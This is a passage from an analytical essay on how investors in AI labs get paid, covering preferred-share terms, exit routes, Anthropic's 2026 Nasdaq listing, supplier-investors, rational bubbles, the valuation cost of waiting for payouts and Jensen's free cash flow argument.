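In 43.8% of them, the preferred shares also carried a *cumulative dividend*, typically 8% a year. The company doesn't have to pay it, but any unpaid amount adds to the investors' liquidation preference, much like interest building up on a loan. Investors have little reason to press for the cash, since a fund that has just given a company $100 million to spend gains little from getting $8 million back each year.

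If the fund in the example has this dividend, without compounding, the unpaid amount reaches $48 million after six years and raises the fund's liquidation preference to $148 million. The table shows what the fund receives at different sale prices, ignoring debts and other preferred shareholders. *Participating* preferred shares, which appeared in about two-fifths of the contracts, let investors collect their preference and then share in the remaining proceeds.

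| Sale price | Common shares (7%) | Convertible preferred | Participating preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100m | $7m | $100m | $100m |
| $500m | $35m | $148m | $173m |
| $2,000m | $140m | $148m | $278m |
| $20,000m | $1,400m | $1,400m | $1,538m |

With ordinary convertible shares, the dividend clause protects the fund only if the company sells for less than about $2.1 billion, when the fund would use its preference. Above that price, the fund gets more by converting its shares and taking 7% of the total, so the unpaid dividends don't add to its payout.

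Even the participating investors usually lose their extra claim when a company lists on a stock exchange. About 95% of the contracts required preferred shares to convert automatically into common shares if the listing was successful enough, which typically meant a share price at least three times what the investors had paid.

In 78.7% of the investments, the contract also let investors require the company to buy back their shares for cash, typically after five years. A company that has spent its money on growth may be unable to pay, and about a third of these contracts then gave the investors control of the board or the right to sell the company. Investors in a successful company would rarely demand a buyback, even if it had the money, because the price was typically the liquidation preference. The fund in the example would give up shares worth $1.4 billion for $148 million.

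These contracts are decades old, and Kaplan and Strömberg obtained them from firms they had a relationship with. An AI lab that investors compete to fund can probably negotiate easier terms, which would make cash dividends even less likely.

### Four kinds of exit

Investors call the new shares that a company creates and sells *primary*, and the existing shares that a current holder sells *secondary*.

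| Exit | Who pays | Who receives the cash |
|---|---|---|
| Private resale | Another investor | The holder who sells |
| Tender offer | Outside investors, or the company | Staff and early investors who accept |
| Takeover | The acquiring company | All shareholders, with preferred holders first in line |
| Stock market listing | Members of the public and investment funds | The company for primary shares, existing holders for secondary shares |

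Investors can also sell their shares privately before a company lists on a stock exchange. The failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested in Anthropic in 2021, and its bankruptcy estate sold Anthropic shares to institutions in 2024 for a reported $884 million, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, a page from Augment, a marketplace for private companies' shares. The money went to the estate to repay FTX's creditors, not to Anthropic. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* reports that some Anthropic employees also sold shares privately to investors before the company listed. Private sellers often have to accept a lower price than they could get on a stock exchange, because few buyers have good information about a private company and the company may have to approve the transfer.

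In a **tender offer**, the company organises a sale for many shareholders at once. It sets a price and a deadline, and usually finds outside investors to buy the shares. Current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares this way in October 2025, at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. The buyers supplied the cash, so the sale could go ahead even though OpenAI had a large operating loss that year. A tender offer helps employees who would otherwise prefer a dividend because they cannot sell their shares. If the company itself buys the shares, the tender offer is a buyback and counts as a payout.

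In a **takeover**, the acquirer pays the company's shareholders directly, and liquidation preferences determine how they divide the price. If the acquirer pays with its own shares, the investors don't exit until they sell those shares. By the end of 1999, acquirers had bought 13% of the companies in Kaplan and Strömberg's sample, and another 25% had listed on a stock exchange. Most of the rest had not yet given their investors an exit, though many were only a few years old. A takeover of one of the largest AI labs is hard to imagine because hardly any company could afford it.

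**Stock market listing.** In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the public and its shares begin to trade on an exchange. Existing shareholders may sell some of their shares in the offering, but they usually sell most of them later on the exchange.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, about five years after its founding. It had considered letting existing shareholders sell in the offering, which SpaceX had not done when it listed in June, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. A few existing shareholders did sell, but almost all the shares sold were new.

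In its last filing before setting the price, the company planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 and a larger offering. The banks running the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million new shares. The final figures come from Anthropic's (2026) closing announcement two days later.

| Stage | New shares | Existing shares | New shares as part of the offering |
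|---|---|---|---|
| Last filing, 17 November | 801.4m | 23.6m | 97.1% |
| Pricing, 18 November | 956.4m | 23.6m | 97.6% |
| Closing, 20 November | 1,103.4m | 23.6m | 97.9% |

The offering raised $93.5 billion before fees, of which Anthropic received $91.6 billion and the selling shareholders about $2 billion. The widely reported figure of $81.3 billion is the total before the banks used their option to buy more shares. Anthropic also sold $26.0 billion of new shares at the same price to seven technology companies in a private deal, which brought its proceeds to about $117.6 billion.

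The $83 price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). This *fully diluted* valuation includes shares the company may still have to issue, for example to staff who hold options. It implies about 18 billion shares, so existing holders sold only about 0.13% of the company in the offering.

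Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* names Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia as the firms that led the round in May. Their shares rose by less than the company's valuation, because the $1.5 trillion included money that new investors had just put in. If both valuations count shares in the same way, and nothing else changed, the May investors had gained roughly 40% in six months, most of it still on paper.

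#### The first day of trading

The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, 34% above the offering price, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They fell to about $97 within half an hour and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offering price (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*). Someone who bought at the opening price had lost 13% by the close. Worries about AI also drove the main US share indexes to seven-month lows that day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

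None of the 17% gain went to Anthropic, which had already sold its shares at $83. It would have raised almost $16 billion more by selling them all at the closing price of $97, but it might not have found enough buyers at that price. Its existing shareholders did benefit from the higher price on the shares they kept.

#### When staff and early investors could sell

Before a listing, existing shareholders usually promise the banks not to sell for a set period, called a lock-up. Anthropic made an exception for its staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that current and former employees, along with directors and officers who were not founders, could sell up to 10% of the group's locked-up holdings, or 316 million shares, from the first day of trading.

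At the closing price, 316 million shares were worth about $30.7 billion, more than 15 times what existing holders sold in the offering. Staff may have sold far fewer shares than the limit allowed.

Other restricted shares could become available 27, 48, 62 and 76 days after the date of the prospectus, subject to conditions. Until then, an investor with a stake worth billions could not sell most of it. The share price might also have fallen by then, because the offering put only about 6% of the company's shares on the market and more holders can sell as each lock-up ends. Jack Selby, who runs the venture firm Copper Sky, warned that the end of insider lock-ups could contribute to a wider fall in share prices.

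OpenAI plans to go public in 2027, according to Stan. Until it does, its investors and staff depend on private resales and tender offers.

### Investors who receive cash before an exit

Microsoft can receive money from OpenAI without selling its shares, because it also has a contract for about 20% of OpenAI's revenue. Sevilla and colleagues note that neither company has publicly confirmed the percentage and that Microsoft also shares some revenue with OpenAI. If the 20% applied to all of OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion, Microsoft received about $2.6 billion before subtracting what it paid back. An ordinary shareholder with 20% of OpenAI would have received nothing, because the company had no profit to distribute.

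A revenue share is paid before shareholders can receive any profit. For every $100 of revenue, a lab with a gross margin of 33% has $33 left after serving its customers. If it gives $20 to a partner, only $13 remains for staff, research and eventually its owners. The shares should be worth less to a buyer while the contract lasts. The partner gains from any increase in revenue, including sales that lose money for the lab.

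Under their October 2025 agreement, OpenAI was due to keep paying Microsoft until a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work. In early 2026, Sevilla and colleagues saw the companies' renegotiation of the deal as a sign that it was a real obstacle to OpenAI becoming profitable.

OpenAI also used to limit how much its investors could make. When it set up a for-profit company controlled by its non-profit parent in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. An investor who supplied $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. The cap did not guarantee investors any income, and the company had no profits to give them while it kept losing money. In October 2025 OpenAI turned this company into a public benefit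 corporation with ordinary shares, so investors' gains from a rise in the share price are no longer capped.

### Investors who are also suppliers

Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google owns about 14%, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading* (Dina, 2026). Both also rent computing capacity to Anthropic, so some of the money they invest comes back to them as payments for cloud services.

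Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of a lab's shares and the lab spends the $10 billion on the cloud company's services. If the services cost $6 billion to provide, the cloud company makes a gross profit of $4 billion and owns the shares, so it has in effect paid $6 billion for a $10 billion stake. This calculation overstates the benefit if the lab would have bought the services from the cloud company anyway.

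The supplier's gross profit can also make it too willing to support the lab's spending. For example, the supplier might own 15% of a lab that buys $100 million of extra compute, which turns out to be worth only $80 million to the lab. The supplier loses $3 million as a shareholder, which is 15% of the $20 million loss, but gains $40 million as the seller, at the same margin as before. The other shareholders lose the remaining $17 million. A supplier's support for a lab's plan to spend more on compute is therefore weaker evidence that the plan is good.

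The private deal alongside Anthropic's listing involved more suppliers. Anthropic sold the $26.0 billion of shares to Google, Microsoft, the chip companies AMD, Broadcom, Nvidia and TSMC, and the memory maker Micron. That amount is more than a third of the $70 billion Anthropic has committed to spend on compute and infrastructure over a year, though not all of that spending will go to these seven companies. The shares have no votes, which limits the suppliers' influence over how much Anthropic spends.

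A supplier can also report a profit on its stake without receiving any cash. Augment cites a Fortune report that roughly half of Amazon's and Google's recent gains in AI profit came from raising the recorded value of their Anthropic holdings. The same rise in valuation caused Anthropic's very large accounting losses on its convertible notes. Amazon and Google would have to sell shares to turn their gains into cash, like any other investor, but Anthropic pays its cloud bills regardless of its share price.

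### What the buyer examines

Some early investors have made a lot of money by selling their shares long before the company earned a profit. Sevilla and colleagues point out that Uber built up a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years of losses before turning a profit in 2023. It had listed on the stock market in 2019, so early investors could sell four years before the company's first profitable year.

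But an early investor needs a buyer, and the buyer has to estimate what the company will earn later. Suppose the buyer in the $20 billion takeover wants a 10% annual return over five years. The business has to be worth about $32.2 billion at the end. If investors pay 20 times free cash flow for established companies of this kind, the business will need about $1.6 billion of free cash flow a year by then.

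A buyer who studies the accounts may conclude that the company will reach only $800 million in free cash flow, because much of its revenue comes from customers who cost nearly as much to serve as they pay. With the other assumptions unchanged, that buyer will offer about $9.9 billion. The venture fund will then receive $695 million instead of $1.4 billion, even though the company's revenue is the same and the fund will have sold its stake before the free cash flow arrives. An early investor therefore can't safely support spending that only makes revenue look larger, unless it expects to find a buyer who won't check the accounts carefully.

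Buyers can check a company's finances in its prospectus. Months before Anthropic's listing, Rolfes (2026) asked in *Anthropic*, a research note for the data company PitchBook, what the prospectus would have to show to justify a valuation of $965 billion. When the prospectus came out, Mowshowitz pointed to the company's positive cash flow, its slower growth in the third quarter and its compute commitments of roughly $800 billion. The $131 billion Anthropic held in June and the proceeds of the listing together cover less than a third of those commitments, so customers or future investors will have to supply the rest.

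Analysts disagreed about what the shares were worth. As trading began, the brokerage Needham set a target price of $150, according to Dina, while the average target among five analysts who recommended buying was about $116. Jay Goldberg of Seaport Global gave neither a rating nor a target.

Buyers can still overpay, particularly in a boom, and an investor who sells to them keeps the money. A venture fund with a large stake in a listed company has less chance to sell at an inflated price, because it may have to wait for its lock-up to end. If the company reports disappointing cash flow in the meantime, the fund's shares fall before it can sell.

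## Why the share price still depends on future payouts

A company's share price usually depends on the money it will eventually pay shareholders, even if each investor plans to sell. Investors can profit from resale alone while the price keeps rising. But the price each buyer will pay depends on the payouts they expect while they own the shares and the price they expect when they sell, which depends in turn on the payouts later buyers expect.

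### The price identity

Suppose a share will pay $5 in a year, its owner can then sell it for $105, and investors require a return of 10%. The total of $110 is worth $100 today, so that is what they will pay. In general,

P₀ = (D₁ + P₁) / (1 + r)

where P₀ is today's price, D₁ is next year's payout, P₁ is the price just after that payout, and r is the required return. Next year's buyer will work out P₁ in the same way, from D₂ and P₂. Substituting that into the equation, and repeating the step for T years, gives

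P₀ = D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + ... + D_T/(1 + r)^T + P_T/(1 + r)^T

Here D covers all the cash that shareholders receive because they own the shares, including the price an acquirer pays in a takeover and whatever remains if the company closes. An investor who sells after a year doesn't collect the later payouts but still depends on them, because they determine what the buyer will pay.

The last term is today's value of what the share will sell for after T years. If the $100 share's price and payouts both grow at 5% a year, a resale in ten years accounts for $63 of today's price, a resale in 50 years for $10, and one in 100 years for about $1. Payouts before the resale account for the rest, which approaches the full price as T increases.

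If the share price grows at 10% a year forever, the resale is always worth $100 today, no matter how far in the future it happens, so the share can have a price without ever paying investors anything.

### Rational bubbles

*Rational Bubbles* (Hirano and Toda, 2024) defines a rational bubble as a case where the present value of the resale price never shrinks to zero, however distant the sale. The share price is then higher than the value of all future payouts, because investors are buying partly in order to resell. They don't have to be foolish to do this. If they want a 10% return and a share that pays nothing rises by 10% every year, each owner earns that return.

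The classic example, from the economist Paul Samuelson in 1958, is paper money. Young workers trade goods for notes that have no use in themselves because they expect to spend the notes in old age on goods from the next generation. This works only if there is no last generation. If everyone knew that people would stop accepting the notes in 2100, nobody would take them in 2099, so nobody would take them in 2098, and so on back to today.

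A bubble also has to keep growing. If $1.5 trillion of shares rose by 10% a year in a world economy that started at $100 trillion and grew by 5%, in about 90 years they would be worth more than the whole world produces in a year, and eventually nobody could afford to buy them. A bubble that might burst has to grow even faster to compensate holders for the risk. With a 10% chance of collapse each year, it needs to rise by about 22% in every year it survives to return 10% on average.

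Santos and Woodford (1997), in *Rational Asset Pricing Bubbles*, showed that if the present value of everything the economy will ever produce is finite, the price of an asset such as a share has to equal the value of its payouts. They concluded that the conditions for rational bubbles are "relatively fragile". Under their result, bubbles are possible mainly in economies where interest rates stay below the growth rate, since that can make the present value of future output infinite.

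Hirano and Toda argue the other side in *Bubble Necessity Theorem* (2023). They consider an economy in which an asset's dividends grow more slowly than the economy but faster than the interest rate would be without a bubble. Without a bubble, the dividends would be worth an infinite amount, which is impossible, so every possible outcome includes a bubble, which pushes interest rates up. Their survey *Bubble economics* (2024) describes such bubbles as a permanent overvaluation, not the boom and crash most people mean by the word.

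This theory gives little support to someone who buys AI shares hoping to resell them within a few years. A more ordinary kind of overpricing is easier to believe. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) reviews models in which optimists set the price because pessimists cannot easily bet against the shares. Pessimists usually do this by borrowing shares and selling them, which may be hard just after a listing, when most holders still cannot trade. This overpricing can last for years, but it ends with somebody holding shares worth less than they paid.

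### "Not yet" and "never"

Suppose two companies each generate $100 million of free cash flow next year and invest all of it at 10%, the return investors require. One will start paying shareholders in ten years. The other is permanently barred from paying dividends, buying back shares, accepting a takeover, or closing and distributing its assets. Their accounts would be identical for a decade, but the first would be worth $1 billion and the second nothing, unless a bubble supported its price.

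A high share price can be reasonable even if the company has never paid a dividend. Anthropic has ruled out dividends only in the near term, so investors buying its shares have to judge how large later payouts must be to make up for the wait.

### What waiting costs

Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when it listed. If they require a 10% annual return and receive no payouts for ten years, the company must be worth about $3.9 trillion by then ($1.5 trillion × 1.1¹⁰).

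If payouts then grow by 4% a year, the growth formula puts the first payout, due a year after the wait ends, at $3.89 trillion × (10% - 4%), or about $233 billion. The table shows how that amount changes with the length of the wait.

| Years without a payout | Value needed at the end of the wait | First yearly payout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,500bn | $90bn |
| 5 | $2,416bn | $145bn |
| 10 | $3,891bn | $233bn |
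| 15 | $6,266bn | $376bn |

The payout after ten years would have to be more than three times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. A required return of 8% lowers the payout to about $130 billion, while 12% raises it to about $373 billion. If Anthropic has a 50% chance of never paying anything, the first payout in the successful case would have to be about $467 billion.

People often ignore how long investors must wait for payouts when they work out what a company has to earn to justify its valuation. Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, calculates that a mature company valued at $1.4 trillion, or 25 times earnings, needs about $56 billion of lasting yearly profit, which is $280 billion of revenue at a 20% margin. If the company takes ten years to mature and pays nothing in the meantime, it needs about $145 billion of yearly profit and $726 billion of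 revenue by then to give investors a 10% yearly return.

#### New shares

The figures above don't account for dilution. If the company issues more shares, its total payouts must be larger for today's shareholders to earn their 10%.

| Growth in the number of shares | Part of the company today's holders own after ten years | Value needed | First yearly payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $3.9tn | $233bn |
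| 2% a year | 82% | $4.7tn | $285bn |
| 5% a year | 61% | $6.3tn | $380bn |

Anthropic's share count would grow by roughly 2% a year if it repeated its November public offering every three years. Paying staff in shares would add about 0.3% a year, assuming share-based pay stayed at its third-quarter rate and the shares were issued at the listing price.

Dilution does not make existing shareholders poorer if the company earns at least 10% on the money it raises. But if the company spends the money on compute that only keeps customers from leaving for a rival, it will have more shareholders to pay without any extra cash.

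### How the share price pays for growth

A high share price makes it cheaper to raise money. A company worth $1,500 billion can raise $100 billion by selling about 6% of itself, whereas a company worth $300 billion has to sell 25%. Raising money cheaply helps the company grow, and that growth supports the high price.

Suppose a lab has revenue of $50 billion and pays for all its growth by selling new shares. Each year it raises 5% of its value, and every dollar it raises adds 40 cents of yearly revenue.

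| Value as a multiple of revenue | Value | Money raised | Revenue added | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $1,000bn | $50bn | $20bn | 40% |
| 10 | $500bn | $25bn | $10bn | 20% |
| 5 | $250bn | $12.5bn | $5bn | 10% |

If investors pay 20 times revenue for a lab because they expect 40% growth, it will grow by 40%. If they become more pessimistic and pay only 10 times revenue, it will grow by 20%, which may seem to prove them right. Either price can appear justified for a while, whether or not the new revenue will ever produce cash for shareholders.

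An inflated share price can also make wasteful spending look attractive. Suppose a lab's business is worth $300 billion but investors value it at $1,500 billion. The lab sells $100 billion of new shares and spends the money on a project worth $50 billion. The original shareholders now own about 94% of a company worth $350 billion. Their stake is worth $328 billion, so they are $28 billion better off even though the project lost $50 billion. The new shareholders paid $100 billion for a stake worth about $22 billion. If the lab had kept the cash, the original shareholders would have gained $75 billion, so their profit came from selling overpriced shares, and the project reduced it.

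#### When growth disappoints

When an AI lab's growth slows, investors value it at a lower multiple of revenue. The lab then has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount, and give its staff more shares to keep their pay the same. If it raises less, it can buy less compute, which slows growth further. It must still pay for the compute it has already committed to buy, even if its share price falls.

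*The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026) treats these commitments as a source of default risk and gives Anthropic a bond rating of BB+, one step below investment grade. Damodaran expects the company to answer that this risk is lower because a large listed company can raise new capital. But raising capital becomes expensive when the share price falls, which is also when the company is most likely to need it.

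Phalippou reports from Anthropic's 10 November filing that its commitments had reached $900.9 billion, with about $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, it would total about $290 billion over that period. Anthropic also has roughly $250 billion from the cash and investments it held in June and November's share sales. Together, these sums would pay for the compute but leave less than $90 billion for staff and everything else over more than four years.

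Anthropic could survive a long period of low share prices if its revenue kept growing, because it has already raised so much money. OpenAI is more vulnerable because its revenue covers less than half of its costs and it will need to raise money again sooner.

### What happened to companies that listed at a loss

Investors have become much more willing to buy newly listed shares in companies that lose money. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, has collected data on 9,343 American listings since 1980. *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2026) gives the proportion of these companies that lost money in the year before listing and the average rise in share price on the first day of trading.

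| Years | Listings that had lost money | First-day rise, loss-making | First-day rise, profitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1989 | 19% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| 1990–1998 | 32% | 15.9% | 14.3% |
| 1999–2000 | 78% | 71.1% | 41.4% |
| 2001–2010 | 46% | 10.1% | 13.0% |
| 2011–2025 | 70% | 24.8% | 19.8% |

Some of the increase comes from biotechnology and drug companies, which often list before they have anything to sell. They made up about a quarter of listings after 2000, and only 4% of them were profitable. The share of newly listed technology companies that were profitable also fell from 91% in 1980 to 14% in 1999, and was 24% in 2025.

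On average, investors in loss-making companies did not do well. The figures below come from the 2025 edition of Ritter's data and cover listings from 1980 to 2023. They show the three-year return to someone who bought at the end of the first day of trading. The last column is that return minus the overall stock market's return.

| Yearly sales before listing | Profitable? | Average return | Compared with the market |
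|---|---|---|---|
| Any | No | -0.6% | -30.5 points |
| Any | Yes | 34.0% | -12.7 points |
| Under $100m | No | -10.2% | -40.5 points |
| Under $100m | Yes | 25.7% | -25.3 points |
| Over $100m | No | 26.6% | -2.3 points |
| Over $100m | Yes | 40.3% | -3.0 points |

Among companies with over $100 million of sales, the loss-making ones did about as well against the market as the profitable ones. When Ritter compared each company with older ones of similar size and valuation, the loss-making companies did somewhat worse, trailing their matches by 5.8 points while the profitable ones beat theirs by 5.6. In Charles Schwab's *Are Initial Public Offerings (IPOs) Worth It?*, Ritter said that "sales" separate the best listings from the worst. Investors seem to have made their worst mistakes with companies that, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, had little business.

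Results for technology companies depend on whether the internet boom is included. Loss-making technology companies with over $100 million of sales beat the market by 11 percentage points over three years if 1999 and 2000 are left out. But venture-backed technology companies that listed between 1999 and 2024 lost 13% on average and trailed the market by about 20 percentage points. More than two-fifths of them listed in 1999 or 2000.

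Buyers in those two years also paid high prices relative to sales. The median technology company listed at 26.5 times its previous year's sales in 1999 and 31.7 times in 2000, compared with 11.8 times in 2025. Anthropic listed at $1.5 trillion, about 42 times its revenue of about $35 billion for the year to September 2026. This slightly exaggerates the difference, because the $1.5 trillion includes shares that Anthropic may still have to issue, while Ritter counts only existing shares. Anthropic was also growing far faster than most companies do, and it was much larger than the median technology company that listed in 1999, which had $12 million of sales.

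Ritter's data can't show whether early losses led to large payouts later. A three-year return is mostly the change in a share's resale price, so it could be high just because the next buyers were even more optimistic.

### Two readings of today's prices

AI valuations can be read as forecasts of very large payouts. Damodaran, who teaches at New York University, estimated before the listing that Anthropic was worth $1.48 trillion, almost exactly the price investors later paid. According to 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026), he expected revenue of about $1 trillion by 2036 and an operating margin of 27% or a little more. That would mean an operating profit of at least $270 billion before tax, roughly what a $233 billion payout the following year would require.

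To reach $1 trillion by 2036, Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by about 31% a year from its third-quarter rate. Damodaran's range for revenue that year is $200 billion to $1.5 trillion. At the bottom of that range, the same margin would produce only about $54 billion.

Other forecasts are just as sensitive. PitchBook (2026) estimated that even the earlier $965 billion valuation required $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030, with gross margins of 40% to 50%. If the margin fell below 35%, the company would be worth 70% to 81% less. *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’* (Dina, 2026) reports that New Constructs, a research firm, thought Anthropic might be worth only $144 billion. Phalippou doubts that anyone can attach meaningful probabilities to such forecasts, because rivals are close behind and suppliers of chips, computing and electricity may capture much of the profit.

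Investors may instead be relying on resale. Damodaran himself predicted that buyers would price Anthropic rather than value it, using measures such as annualised revenue. According to a report carried by Euronext, which runs several European stock exchanges, people involved in the listing were looking for comparable companies. Palantir traded at 53 times its expected 2026 revenue, and SpaceX and Cloudflare at 41.6 times. Comparing companies lets buyers set a price without estimating payouts. This is a sensible shortcut if the market has valued the other companies correctly, but otherwise the new company's price repeats the same mistake.

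Wang and Chen think both readings are partly right. They find that the largest suppliers of AI chips and equipment have strong revenue and profits, but they see signs of a bubble in highly valued private AI labs and in AI applications that make little profit. They wrote in May, before Anthropic published its accounts, and the company's positive cash flow has since somewhat weakened the case that it is part of a bubble.

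Share prices alone can't show whether a rapid rise is a bubble, because prices can also rise rapidly when investors have good reason to expect much more profit. Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, tested 12 large companies for "explosive" periods, in which a price grows at an accelerating pace instead of wandering up and down. They found strong recent episodes at Alphabet and the chipmaker TSMC, and an earlier one at Nvidia between January and August 2024. They call these episodes bubbles, but also report that the dates match changes in the companies' earnings.

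A better test is whether the cash available for each share grows towards the amount needed to justify the price. Someone who paid $83 for an Anthropic share in 2026 and receives nothing for ten years needs it to be worth about $215 in 2036. If payouts then start and grow by 4% a year, the first has to be about $13 a share. Per-share figures account for any new shares the company issues.

If Anthropic's share price reflects a forecast of future payouts, estimates of its 2037 free cash flow should move towards $13 a share as that year approaches, even after subtracting the cost of paying staff in shares. If investors come to expect the payouts a year later than before, they should also expect them to be 10% larger, or the price should fall. If the price instead reflects what investors hope to resell the shares for, it should keep rising while the expected payouts move further into the future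 without growing.

Once payouts begin, the ratio of the price to the yearly payout will provide more evidence. In the example, it would settle at about 17. *Rational Bubbles Attached to Real Assets* (2024) explains that a rational bubble cannot exist while this ratio stays within some limit. A ratio that kept climbing for decades would therefore suggest that investors were buying shares to resell them. A crash would be much weaker evidence, because investors who had honestly forecast Anthropic's payouts would also sell if they learned that their forecast was wrong.

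## When managers keep money that shareholders would be better off receiving

A company's share price depends on payouts to shareholders, which happen only if its directors approve them. Managers may prefer to keep the money and spend it on growth, even after the company has run out of good projects.

### Jensen's argument

Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, made the best-known case against retention. Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, calls Jensen's work on conflicts between managers and owners the cornerstone of modern corporate finance. The argument has three premises:

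1. Managers gain when their company grows. They control more resources, their pay tends to rise with sales, and they have more promotions to offer their staff.
2. Keeping cash spares managers from outside scrutiny. A company that pays out its cash has to ask investors to fund its next project, and they may refuse.
3. Competition does not reliably stop waste. It is often weaker in new activities and in unusually profitable ones, and the profitable ones produce much of the spare cash.

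Jensen concluded that managers with plenty of cash and few good projects tend to invest the money in projects that return less than the cost of capital or let the organisation become inefficient.

Jensen called this money "free cash flow", which he defined as the cash left after a company has funded every project with a positive net present value. The accounting measure of the same name subtracts whatever the company spent on buildings and equipment, whether or not the spending was worthwhile. A company that wastes all its spare cash on new buildings can therefore report free cash flow of zero.

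Raising the dividend is a weak remedy, because the board can cut it later. Jensen preferred debt, because lenders can take a company to bankruptcy court if it stops paying. Suppose a firm has $100m of spare cash every year and a 10% cost of capital. If it pays all of that cash to shareholders, their shares are worth $1,000m. If managers instead put it into projects worth only 50 cents for each dollar spent, the shares are worth $500m. Now suppose the firm borrows $600m at 10% and gives the money to shareholders. Interest takes $60m a year, leaving managers $40m to misspend, so the shares are worth $200m. Shareholders then have $800m in cash and shares instead of $500m, although the managers are no better at investing. But the debt could bankrupt the firm in a bad year, and Jensen accepted that beyond some point, more borrowing does more harm than good.

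Jensen drew on more than a dozen studies of how share prices react when companies change their financing. Prices rose 21.9% over two days when companies issued debt in exchange for their shares, and fell 9.9% when they did the reverse. But Myers and Majluf's theory also predicts that investors will take a sale of shares as bad news, so these price changes don't show that investors were worried about waste.

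Jensen also pointed to leveraged buyouts, in which investors buy a company mostly with borrowed money. Very few had gone bankrupt by 1986, though Jensen wrote that a thorough test would need another recession. Kaplan and Stein (1993), in *The Evolution of Buyout Pricing and Financial Structure in the 1980s*, reported that by the end of 1991, after another recession had begun, 22 of 83 large buyouts from the second half of the 1980s had defaulted, compared with one of 41 from the first half.

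### Oil companies with too much cash

Jensen's main example is the American oil industry. Crude oil prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, which made existing wells very profitable. Then people used less oil, while interest rates and the cost of exploration rose. The average return on the industry's assets was high, but the return on a new well was low. Jensen argued that the industry needed to shrink just when it had the most money.

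In 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion, 28% of the total for 200 leading American firms. They kept exploring for oil, but a study of 30 large oil firms found that their exploration and development spending earned less than 10% before tax, on average, between 1982 and 1984. Estimates of the value of their discoveries ranged from less than 60 cents to 90 cents per dollar spent. Oil companies also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought the retailer Marcor, and Exxon bought the office equipment maker Vydec.

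Investors seem to have noticed that oil companies were spending too much on exploration. Between 1975 and 1981, oil companies' shares tended to fall when they announced more exploration, whereas other industrial companies' shares tended to rise when they announced more investment. Phillips, Unocal and Arco later bought back between 25% and 53% of their shares and cut their capital spending, Phillips and Unocal under threat of takeover and Arco voluntarily. Their shareholders gained between 20% and 35%, or $6.6 billion in total. Diamond Shamrock cut its dividend and spent more on exploration, and its market value fell by 2%.

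Jensen acknowledged that some of the bad investments were bad luck, because the minerals industry collapsed after oil companies had bought into it. *Cash Flow and Investment* (Lamont, 1997) provides a cleaner test of whether companies invest more when they have more cash. When the oil price crashed in 1986, oil companies cut investment in their non-oil businesses too. Cheaper oil had not made those businesses' projects worse, so the companies' spending must have depended partly on how much cash they had. Lamont's finding alone doesn't show whether the cuts ended wasteful spending or deprived good projects of money.

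### Companies that must keep asking for money

Jensen said debt is less important for disciplining managers at fast-growing companies that have large, profitable projects and no spare cash. These companies regularly have to raise money from investors. Each time, investors judge the company, its managers and its plans, and the price they offer makes that judgment public.

OpenAI fits this description because its revenue covers less than half of its costs. If investors lost confidence in its research spending, they could stop funding it. But this check only works if investors examine the spending carefully. During a boom they may compete to buy shares, and suppliers who invest in a lab can gain from its spending even when it is wasteful.

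Anthropic has less need to raise money again soon, because its share sales in November added to reserves that were already large. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that part of this money replaced financing with conditions attached. Google had offered another $20 billion on certain conditions, and AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of shares as its chips reached delivery and deployment milestones. In November, Google bought about $10 billion of shares straight away and AMD bought $2.5 billion, and both amounts counted towards what they had promised. The money makes Anthropic safer, but Anthropic no longer has to meet those conditions to get it.

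*Corporate Cash Reserves and Acquisitions* (Harford, 1999) found that American firms with unusually large cash reserves were more likely to attempt takeovers. On average, these bids destroyed seven cents of value for every dollar of excess cash the bidder held. Anthropic can reasonably reply that its cash isn't excess, because it owes about $70 billion for compute and infrastructure within a year.

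If managers have overestimated demand, a compute commitment obliges the company to overspend, which is the problem Jensen recommended debt to prevent. Like debt, the commitment ties up future cash in payments that managers cannot easily avoid. But interest goes to investors, whereas these payments buy more compute.

### When companies start paying

Most young companies pay no dividends. Fama and French (2001) found in *Disappearing Dividends* that the share of listed American companies paying a dividend, excluding utilities and financial firms, fell from 66.5% in 1978 to 20.8% in 1999. This was partly because many small, unprofitable, fast-growing companies had listed. But companies had also become less likely to pay dividends regardless of their size, profits or growth, and this contributed at least as much to the decline.

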